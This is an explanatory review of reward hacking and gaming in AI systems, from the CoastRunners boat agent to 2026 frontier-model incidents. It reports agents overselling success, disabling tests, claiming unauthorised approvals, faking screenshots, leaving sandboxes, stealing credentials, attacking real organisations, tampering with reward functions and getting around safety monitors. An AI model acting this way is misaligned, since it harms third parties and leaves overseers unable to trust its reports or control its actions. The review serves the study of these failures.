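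A company can see more gaming after switching to a model that games less on every fixed set of tasks, if it gives the new model harder tasks. Thaman's table contains an example. Suppose a company uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet for standard tasks, where it exploits 0.6% of the time, and later switches to Claude Opus 4.5 and gives it hard tasks, where it exploits 1.2% of the time. The company sees the rate double, even though Opus 4.5 games less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both kinds of task, at 0.0% against 0.6% on the standard ones and 1.2% against 3.4% on the hard ones. The individual rates are too low to be precise, but the effect doesn't depend on their exact values.

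Which of these two effects is larger depends on how quickly the work gets harder compared with how quickly models improve. METR's time horizons show that the length of tasks models can complete is growing fast, but not what share of real work is near that limit. Gaming should decline if companies mostly use better models to do last year's jobs more reliably, but it may not if they keep giving models tasks at the limit of their ability.

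### What released models can't show about cause

Unlike the controlled experiments, comparisons of released models can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of other changes between releases, however many tasks they include. Reinforcement learning is the hardest of these changes to account for, because it can raise capability and gaming together. Practice on coding problems with automatic tests makes a model better at coding, but it can also make the model better at finding flaws in the tests. NIST, the United States standards agency, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully for this reason. Either flawed training tasks or capability itself could explain the pattern among OpenAI's models. If flawed tasks are the main cause, more capable models would game less once developers repaired those tasks. If capability is the cause, the repairs would help only until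 the models found new flaws to exploit.

The DeepSeek comparison comes closest to separating the effects of training and ability, because it holds the architecture and initial training fixed. Thaman presents it as strong evidence of an association but not as a controlled test, since the rest of the two training pipelines also differed. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but they have similar ability, so ability can't easily explain a more than twentyfold difference in how often they game their tasks.

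Low rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's models may have scored zero on the standard tasks because training reduced their tendency to pursue a high score, or because it trained them to avoid a familiar set of tricks. The small increase on the hard tasks is compatible with either explanation. Developers can also train models against published loopholes, and the uneven results across Roth and colleagues' four cheats suggest that preventing one kind of cheating wouldn't necessarily prevent others.

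These benchmarks measure habits a model acquired in earlier training, under a particular prompt and over a few hours of work at most. They also don't train the model on the flawed score. A model that ignores a loophole in these tests might still learn to use it if thousands of further training steps rewarded it for doing so, as Beigi and colleagues' larger coding models did.

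## Reports from the training and use of frontier systems

Benchmarks measure what a finished model does with a loophole that researchers have prepared. Developers also watch their models through months of training and then in use, and they publish some of what they see, mostly after something has gone wrong. These case reports can prove that a failure happens and show how severe it gets, but they can't show how often it happens, since developers don't write up uneventful runs. They also seldom establish the cause, because developers rarely repeat a training run with one thing changed.

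### Early cases

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. Sixteen are new accounts from the researchers involved. The stories were chosen for being surprising, so their number doesn't show how often such surprises occur, but the early ones are simple enough that the cause is clear.

The best-known report is about a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish ahead of the other boats, and the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016, researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent with the game's score as the reward, assuming a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way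 along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

This agent had no concept of a race. It found a high-reward loop by trial and error, and anyone watching the screen could see the problem. Dharna and colleagues point out that it probably wouldn't have circled if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. Whether a reward is safe therefore depends on the environment as well as the formula.

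Designers often have little choice but to reward a proxy score. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition were trained on the game's points instead, and they stayed in the early levels and killed monsters. Fixing a loophole in the reward doesn't always solve the problem. Agents in the strategy game StarCraft II were rewarded for damaging enemy units. Some of these units have shields that regrow, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents broke the simulator.

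The same kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study of models trained to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. The models learned to recognise which hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### Telling a model not to cheat

A language model, unlike the boat agent, can read an instruction not to cheat. A table from METR's June 2025 report, which Rogero reproduces, gives the share of attempts that involved reward hacking under five versions of a prompt.

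| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of 5, which is consistent with 20 attempts per version. If so, 80% and 70% differ by only two attempts, and the odd rise to 95% is a difference of three. The safest conclusion is that no instruction helped much. Wording made a far larger difference in ImpossibleBench, so an instruction's effect seems to vary widely with the model and the task.

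METR had much better access the following year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how each company used and monitored its models. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived their operators, or both. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, and another made a fake screenshot.

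On the hardest evaluation tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating. On an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the score in about 80% of attempts. Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that models often seem to know they are acting against instructions and take steps to hide it from users.

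METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. So far, the known misconduct has served the assigned task, as one would expect from a faulty objective.

The 44 incidents can't be turned into a rate, because they come from a mix of public documents, private company reports and METR's own tests. The number may also be too low. Companies could redact material or leave the project without an announcement, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

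### A model whose capability nobody could measure

METR (2026) found cheating again in June, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated such runs.

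| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

An example with invented numbers shows why the range is so wide. Suppose a model makes ten attempts each at tasks that take people two, four and eight hours. It succeeds honestly 7, 6 and 4 times, cheats 2, 3 and 5 times, and fails once at each length. If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 70%, 60% and 40%, so the 50% point lies between four and eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 90% at every length, so estimating the 50% point requires extrapolating far beyond the longest task. Discarding the cheating runs gives rates of 88%, 86% and 80%, so the estimate still requires extrapolation and rests on fewer runs.

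Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, while METR's tasks take people a day at most. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

When models game the scorers used to test them, it becomes harder to predict when simple objectives will become inadequate. Published curves of growing capability depend on whether models pass each task's scorer, and passing a scorer is itself a simple objective. Once a model games the scorer often enough, the curve no longer shows how capable the model is.

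METR doubts that the cheating rate it measured reflects only the model, since task wording and the surrounding software can affect it. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The goblins

A faulty reward can spread a habit that isn't cheating. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users could choose a "nerdy" personality until March 2026. OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward that happened to score answers mentioning creatures higher than similar answers that didn't. Models trained with this reward learned to mention creatures.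 OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models, and the habit spread beyond the personality.

OpenAI's figures, given in The Deep Feed (2026), show that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that by GPT-5.4, 66.7% of them came from the 2.5% of traffic that used the nerdy personality. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in that traffic as in the rest. The remaining third came from users who had not chosen the personality, although some of them were presumably asking about goblins.

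Greater capability had no obvious role in this case. The reward contained an unintended preference, training amplified it, and reused outputs spread it to places where the reward had never applied. The models did not exploit a bug or get around a rule. OpenAI says that no failing evaluation or jump in a training metric revealed the problem. People noticed it because goblins are conspicuous, and they might have taken much longer to notice a reward that slightly favoured overconfidence.

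### Ordinary coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 study by Transluce, examines two behaviours in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The first, "overselling success", means making overconfident, misleading or false statements, such as declaring an incomplete task done. The second, "monitor evasion", means weakening the processes that people use to monitor or review the agent's work. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Unlike a collection of incidents, the study can estimate how often the behaviours occur.

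Severe cases of each behaviour appeared in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170 sessions. Agents merged code into the main version of a project without authorisation and claimed approval that review agents hadn't given. Some reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them anyway. At that rate, a developer who runs ten sessions a day would see a severe case of overselling about once every working week.

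The sample may not be typical of all users, and an agent that wrongly declares a job finished may simply be mistaken. Unlike benchmarks, the study avoids the risk that a model will recognise a staged test and behave differently. It also detects behaviour that a count of user complaints would miss, because users who believe an agent's oversold account of its work have no reason to complain.

### The incidents of July 2026

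The most serious cases of 2026 occurred in cybersecurity evaluations. In a typical exercise, an agent has to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The stated objective is to find the flag, but the designers also intend the agent to leave everyone else's computers alone. They usually try to ensure this by isolating the environment rather than including it in the score.

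In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims. Rogero says they were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests. For over two months beforehand, OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal software systems. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later had administrator control of it. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the agents found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attacks soon followed.

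Rogero argues that models were hacking successfully during training, and that continuing to train them reinforced the hacking. This claim is hard to verify from outside, but it fits the quick relapse Beigi and colleagues saw in their coding model.

Anthropic has described four incidents of its own in more detail. All were in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. Four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.

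Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether this belief explained its actions, Anthropic restarted the model at various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding work were much more likely to interpret them as coming from real systems, so the model could evidently judge the evidence better than it did while pursuing the flag. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, and describes the model's willingness to continue despite possible harm as recklessness.

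Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A fuller description of the task might have prevented that incident, but it is doubtful that anything short of explicit proof would have stopped Mythos 5.

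Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal evidence. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. This suggests that such incidents have been rare, though in most of those transcripts the model presumably had no comparable opportunity.

Anthropic had trouble establishing the cause of the incidents, even with complete records. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures and said that the models seemed to believe they were attacking a simulation. It later withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

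*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar incident. One of AISI's cybersecurity tests was misconfigured and impossible to solve, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The model did no damage. Anthropic says its earlier testing had never included an exercise with conflicting signs of realism and no intended solution within its scope. In such exercises, as in ImpossibleBench's contradictory tests, an agent must either give up or break the rules, and it gets no credit for giving up.

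### Training on tasks known to be flawed

Incidents can't separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of its training, but Anthropic has run experiments that come closer. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to hack its reward. They continued a model's initial training on text, 1% of which was invented papers and blog posts about ways to fool automatic tests. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude models, choosing tasks where those tricks worked.

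The model learned to hack its reward, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to accept its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent.

*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes the abstract, which lists three effective remedies: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. Suppose the coding agent's training prompt says that it may pass the tests by any means. The simple objective is unchanged, so the agent still writes the table of memorised answers and is still rewarded for it. But it is now following instructions,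 so training no longer teaches it to break rules for reward, and the broader misbehaviour doesn't develop. Rogero notes that the reasons inoculation prompting works are poorly understood and that later research has found gaps in the protection.

In 2026, Anthropic researchers ran a larger and more realistic test than the first. They used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew were hackable. They named the resulting model Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible example of what ordinary training might have produced if Anthropic had not worked to prevent and detect reward hacking.

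Hacker-Opus learned to hack its training tasks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it left its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside organisations to get an answer key, in some runs after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The version its training started from never made an unauthorised attack.

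Hacker-Opus behaved well, however, when a test had no visible grader and misconduct could earn no reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. They attribute this to the model having learned to pursue reward within each task by almost any means, and its written reasoning often referred to satisfying the grader. The problem is therefore narrower than in the 2025 study but harder to find, and the researchers say that normal behavioural tests would hardly have revealed it.

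Outside Anthropic, researchers trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding tasks without first teaching them any hacks. Both learned to hack and also did so in some unfamiliar tests, but they scored close to zero on the tests for broader misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Learning to hack therefore doesn't always lead to broader misalignment. Partway through training, the researchers added a prompt that forbade hacking in the strongest terms, though training still rewarded it. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, and the models never mentioned the prohibition in the reasoning that the researchers read.

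Rogero describes a related experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 assumptions about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then tested it where the two conflicted. The model favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as training went on. OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. Redwood Research likewise concludes in a November 2026 post that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to hack because this raises their score.

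### Rising capability or flawed training tasks

Comparisons of released models did not establish whether rising capability or training on flawed tasks is the main cause of such failures. The case reports and Anthropic's experiments add some evidence for each explanation.

Failures have clearly become more severe as capability has increased. The boat agent could do nothing worse than drive in circles, while the 2026 agents worked for many hours and broke into real organisations, which a weaker model with the same tendencies couldn't have done.

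The evidence suggests that training affects how often models cheat. Every model that AISI tested attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, but more capable models did not do so more often. AISI concludes that the details of training substantially affect this behaviour. Hacker-Opus is the same size as its starting version but was also trained on flawed tasks, and only Hacker-Opus made unauthorised attacks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learn to exploit loopholes in four simple games without being told to.

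Biased reasoning has generally fallen across Anthropic's production models since the Claude 4 series, which is further evidence that the behaviour can decline. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have the lowest rates on a new test that Anthropic kept out of training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In an experiment, adding more alignment tasks to the reinforcement learning lowered biased reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement.

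This is a company's assessment of its own models, and 30% is still a lot. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would act in a real one.

Anthropic also provides evidence against flawed tasks being the whole explanation. It found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training proceeded, and it could not identify a single root cause. Hacker-Opus shows that flawed tasks can produce this kind of conduct in a model of that size, but it doesn't prove that they did so in Mythos 5.

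The two explanations are also hard to separate, because whether a task is flawed depends on which model attempts it, as with the coding agent's test file. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 tasks, the current model can find a loophole in 50 of them, and the developer catches and repairs 90% of those, leaving five. If the next model can find loopholes in 200, the same 90% leaves 20, and getting back to five would require catching 97.5%. Because greater capability can offset better repair, hacking can fall for several generations and then rise again without any change in the developer's effort. Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

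Measured rates of misbehavior could also fall because training has taught models to avoid detection. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer of these faults, METR might become more worried. Anthropic has already seen a milder version of this problem. When it tried its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the attack because the model's written reasoning, which they read, led them to treat the environment as simulated.

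## Tests of whether capable models can work from complex values stated in words

Several of the models in those reports could identify what was wrong with their conduct but continued anyway. The comprehension claim holds that more capable systems can work from richer statements of value. This could mean that a model can describe what people value, that it can judge particular outcomes by that description reliably enough for its judgments to be used in training, or that it acts on the description when it has a task to complete. Models do much better at the first than at the other two, and much of the argument over richer objectives comes from treating success at one as success at another.

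### Why values seemed too complex to write down

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argued that programmers can't specify a valuable goal directly. One of his examples is Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple recogniser to detect positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, and then have a powerful system try to produce as much positive emotion as possible. Soares replied that such a system would mostly build huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

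Soares explains the failure with Russell's argument about variables that an objective leaves out. Possible futures differ in how many human-shaped objects look happy, how big those objects are and how much moral worth they have. In human experience so far, nearly everything that looked human and happy was a person about two metres tall, so a designer would have no reason to mention size or worth. But the number of objects can be highest only if they are tiny, and tiny objects that can mimic happiness have little moral worth.

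Patching the goal fails here as it did with Nay's financial agent. If the programmers insist on real humans, the system drugs people, and if they forbid drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of people's brains.

The paper assumes but does not defend a thesis from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked. The thesis is that human values are complex, meaning that no simple principle generates all of them, and fragile, meaning that getting one dimension wrong can destroy nearly all the value. The logarithmic version of the four-goods example was fragile in this sense.

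Soares proposed having machines learn values, much as programmers train a system to pick out cats in a video because nobody can write a rule that does it. He expected problems with the training data, because people would label happy humans as good but might never think to include a happy-looking puppet labelled as bad. The system would then have to ask about what the data left unclear, and it might spend weeks asking about wind and altitude before asking whether brains matter. He noted that a system with a good enough model of humans might already have the information to work out which question people care about.

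Current language models seem to have that information. But Soares had also warned that having it isn't enough. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had undermined part of this older worry.

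1. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought two things would be hard: writing an explicit function that matches human judgements of value about as well as an average person does, and getting an AI to care about maximising it.
2. Their main reason for expecting the first to be hard was the complexity of human values.
3. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what users intend, not what they literally say.
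4. It gives these judgements openly, so people can ask a model of this kind whether an outcome is good and use the answer as the function.
5. The first problem is therefore easier than those researchers had suggested, and they should become somewhat more optimistic about alignment.

The fourth step is distinctive. Barnett agrees that the institute never expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. He says a system that merely understands values is of limited use as an objective, because it might lie about them or stay silent. He claimed that people now had something they could query, not that anyone had solved the second problem.

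Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He argued that getting anything into an AI's preferences is unreliable, and that getting something complicated in is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit. In his view, better prediction doesn't solve this problem, just as good ball bearings wouldn't make a perpetual motion machine work.

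Barnett replied that he had explicitly disclaimed the view Yudkowsky was attacking. Another participant restated the disagreement in terms of message length, in a summary Barnett called reasonably accurate. According to that summary, an AI is unlikely to end up by chance with values that take many bits to state, but a programmer can now write a very short instruction, "call GPT and ask it what's good", and the model supplies the rest. The reply, apparently from the institute's Rob Bensinger, was that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves any part of alignment.

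That rejoinder is a little unfair, since a program can consult a model millions of times during training and can't do that with a stranger on the phone. But it is right that Barnett's argument still needs a way to make a system act on the answers. Bensinger asked for a concrete example of how good language ability would help people control a superintelligence. One reply was that developers could make systems think out loud in text that people can read. Developers and evaluators now rely on this, although the written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitors in the Mythos 5 case.

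Bensinger conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Barnett suspects that this explains much of the older pessimism. If machines learned to understand language only shortly before they became dangerous, nobody would have time to use that understanding to specify values.

Soares objected to the standard. He wrote that the hard part is singling out concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them, not knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He doubts that ordinary people can single out such concepts directly either. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement.

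The right standard depends on how hard a system searches for outcomes the judge will rate highly. Suppose a judge wrongly gives its top mark to one plan in a thousand. A committee that submits ten plans has about a 1% chance of including one of these mistakes. A search through a million plans finds about a thousand of them, and it keeps whatever scores highest. The reward models of Gao and colleagues failed in much this way under heavy optimisation. Barnett's third step can therefore be true while the fifth holds only for systems that don't search hard for plans the judge will rate highly.

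A year later, Barnett restated his main point more simply, saying that people around 2015 had imagined an AI that pursues a flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. Evidence since then supports him on literalism. The agents that METR and Anthropic reported on rarely misread their instructions the way the enchanted broom did. They understood a restriction and broke it to finish the task, which is closer to the second problem than to the first.

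### Describing values and judging by them

Models describe values well. In an early example, OpenAI's newer models scored higher than its older ones on Nay's fiduciary questions. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues surveyed 28 language models on more than 1,300 moral scenarios. Most models chose the right answer when it was obvious, as with stopping for a pedestrian, and most expressed uncertainty when it wasn't. Some models' answers also changed with the wording of the question.

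Sensitivity to wording matters more when a model judges than when it describes, because its verdict becomes a score that training then tries to increase. In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models with representative samples of Americans on realistic dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so they could give opposite advice depending on whether they were asked about doing something or refraining from it. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, so chatbots used as judges in the next round of training could bring the same biases to their verdicts.

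General ability doesn't guarantee moral judgement either. *MoReBench* (2025) pairs a thousand moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria that experts considered important in reasoning about them. It reports that a model's scores on mathematics, coding and science don't predict how well it meets those criteria.

A model's judging is easier to check when the standard is exact. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow up to ten simple instructions at once, such as a minimum length. With ten instructions, a judge model passed 65.7% of the answers as fully compliant, while a program that checked the same requirements passed 21.3%. So at least two-thirds of the answers the judge passed broke an instruction.

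The rules were far simpler than those in a constitution, but the judge was still wrong about most of the answers it approved. Stronger judges presumably do better. But if a judge misses violations of "write at least 400 words", training a model on its verdicts may teach the model to appear to follow rules without following them, as in the earlier experiments with reward models.

### Keeping to many requirements at once

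A statement of values with dozens of parts is useful only if a model can take all the parts into account at once. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* by asking 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, then scoring the share that appeared. Kutomanov notes that some reasoning models were almost flawless up to a critical number of words and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. When many words were required, the errors were mostly omissions.

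The result was out of date within a year. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The newest models included all 500 words, so Arize had to raise the number into the thousands. Some models then failed for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to answer when words in the list triggered its safety filter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole allowance on reasoning and wrote no report. Arize says its results are evidence, but not proof, that models can follow long lists of other kinds of instructions.

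That caution is reasonable. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) combined up to 12 constraints drawn from 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last. An answer counted as a success only if it met every constraint. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules about word counts, paragraph counts and required or forbidden words.

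| Test | Requirements | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Up to 500 words to include | Each word | Best model 68% at 500 |
| Arize | Thousands of words to include | Each word | GPT-5.5 about 99% up to 5,000, with one dip |
| Vasileva | Up to 12 mixed constraints | All constraints together | GPT-5.5 below 50% at 7 |
| Eliav | 10 to 160 mixed rules | All rules together | No perfect answers by 80, in any model |

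GPT-5.5 can include 5,000 specified words in a text but can't reliably follow seven constraints. This is partly because a model can insert a word anywhere without tracking it afterwards, but has to track a sentence count until the end. In Vasileva's data, compliance with structural constraints fell twice as fast as compliance with vocabulary constraints.

If failures are independent, a model that meets each requirement with probability $p$ meets all $k$ with probability $p^k$. At 90% each, a model meets all seven requirements 48% of the time. At 95% each, it meets all 80 requirements less than 2% of the time, so Eliav's scores of zero don't imply that the models ignored most of the rules. Vasileva measured how often pairs of constraints fail together and found a very weak link between their failures, which suggests that constraints seldom interfere with one another and that their separate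 failures accumulate.

Averages across models can mislead. When given eight constraints, the 15 models kept each one about 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. If every model had a 41% chance of keeping each constraint, independently of the others, all eight would be kept less than 0.1% of the time. The actual rate can be much higher because the average mixes strong and weak models. For example, if one model independently keeps each constraint 80% of the time and another 2%, they average 41% on each constraint and 8.4% on all eight.

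Newer models did much better. Joint success fell below half at 2 constraints for GPT-5.2, 3 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 7 for GPT-5.5. For Anthropic's models, it did so at 2 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 3 for 4.6 Opus and 6 for 4.7 Opus. In the one direct comparison of size, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored almost the same with 405 billion parameters as with 70 billion. Giving a model time to plan didn't help, and letting it correct itself or try five times let it handle only one or two more constraints. Some of the lowest scores probably reflect a formatting problem, because a few models mixed their reasoning into the text that the program checked.

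Models also struggle with realistic instructions. *AGENTIF* (2025) took its instructions from real agent applications and found that performance generally declined as the instructions grew longer or contained more constraints. According to Kutomanov, even the best model fully complied with fewer than 30% of the instructions. He also describes a 2026 test of 50-turn conversations, in which compliance between the first and last turns fell by more than 11% for a single constraint and by more than 38% for several at once.

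How much this matters for values is debatable. Most of a constitution is irrelevant to any one request, and a request for a working date parser raises perhaps four or five of its concerns. Values also have to be weighed against each other, which is a different skill from satisfying a checklist. A model that misses a word count by two words fails Vasileva's test, even if its answer is good. But the parts of a value statement that protect people are often strict prohibitions, and an agent that works for hours has many chances to break one. A model that obeys a prohibition on 99% of the occasions when it applies has only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred of them without a violation.

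### Acting on written principles

Developers train a model to follow a document, or constitution, rather than relying on a prompt alone. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, examined how long the constitution has to be. During training, a judge model compared answers by a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models trained this way generalised from the principle and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although no rule had mentioned power. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

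That is encouraging for the comprehension claim, because the effect depended on model size and one sentence took the place of many rules. But the experiment measured what chat models wrote about themselves, and those models had no files to edit or tests to pass.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model on the text of its safety rules and teaches it to reason about the relevant ones before answering. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used this method to reduce covert misconduct by agents, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate in o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, a large enough drop to show that training on written principles can change what an agent does. The researchers also found that the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training, so part of the improvement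 may have been a response to being watched.

A model also can't act consistently on a document that contradicts itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate principles, such as being useful to a business and treating its customers fairly. They tested 12 frontier models on these requests and found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' behaviour diverged significantly. Cases of strong disagreement tended to involve a fault in the written specifications, either a direct contradiction between principles or ambiguous wording.

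A longer document covers more of what people care about, but it also creates more pairs of principles that can conflict. These conflicts are the practical form of the problem that Eckersley raised about populations. A simple objective avoids them because it ignores everything that might cause one. When two principles conflict and the text doesn't settle the matter, the model will likely do whatever its training rewarded in similar cases.

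### Whether good conduct spreads as bad conduct does

No document can cover every situation, so a model given a rich objective has to apply its principles to cases the document doesn't mention. The best evidence that models can generalise so broadly comes from training that made a model behave harmfully. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several thousand coding requests in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, about a fifth of the time on a selected set. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. It disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found emergent misalignment when they trained a model on tasks it could pass by cheating.

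Both versions used the same code but differed in what writing it implied about the assistant, so training seems to have changed something like the model's general picture of how it behaves. If narrow training on bad conduct can do that, narrow training on good conduct might too, and a modest number of good examples could produce good behaviour across a wide range of situations. The single-principle experiment at Anthropic fits this idea.

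The effect isn't reliable in either direction. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned to hack without becoming broadly misaligned. The safety training that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried worked only in chats, so good behavior can stay limited to the setting where a model learned it.

Good examples also shape a model's motives less than bad ones do. A well-meaning model would have to change to earn rewards for sabotage, so rewarding sabotage pushes it towards bad motives. But if the training rewards honesty, a well-meaning model and one that only wants the reward both do well, so the training doesn't favour the well-meaning one. Good examples can therefore produce good behaviour for as long as honesty is rewarded, without determining why the model is honest.

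### Knowing what was meant and doing what was rewarded

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these motives apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the OpenAI and Apollo Research study of o3 that Rogero summarised. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model behaves differently from one that cares about the developers' intentions only if it believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

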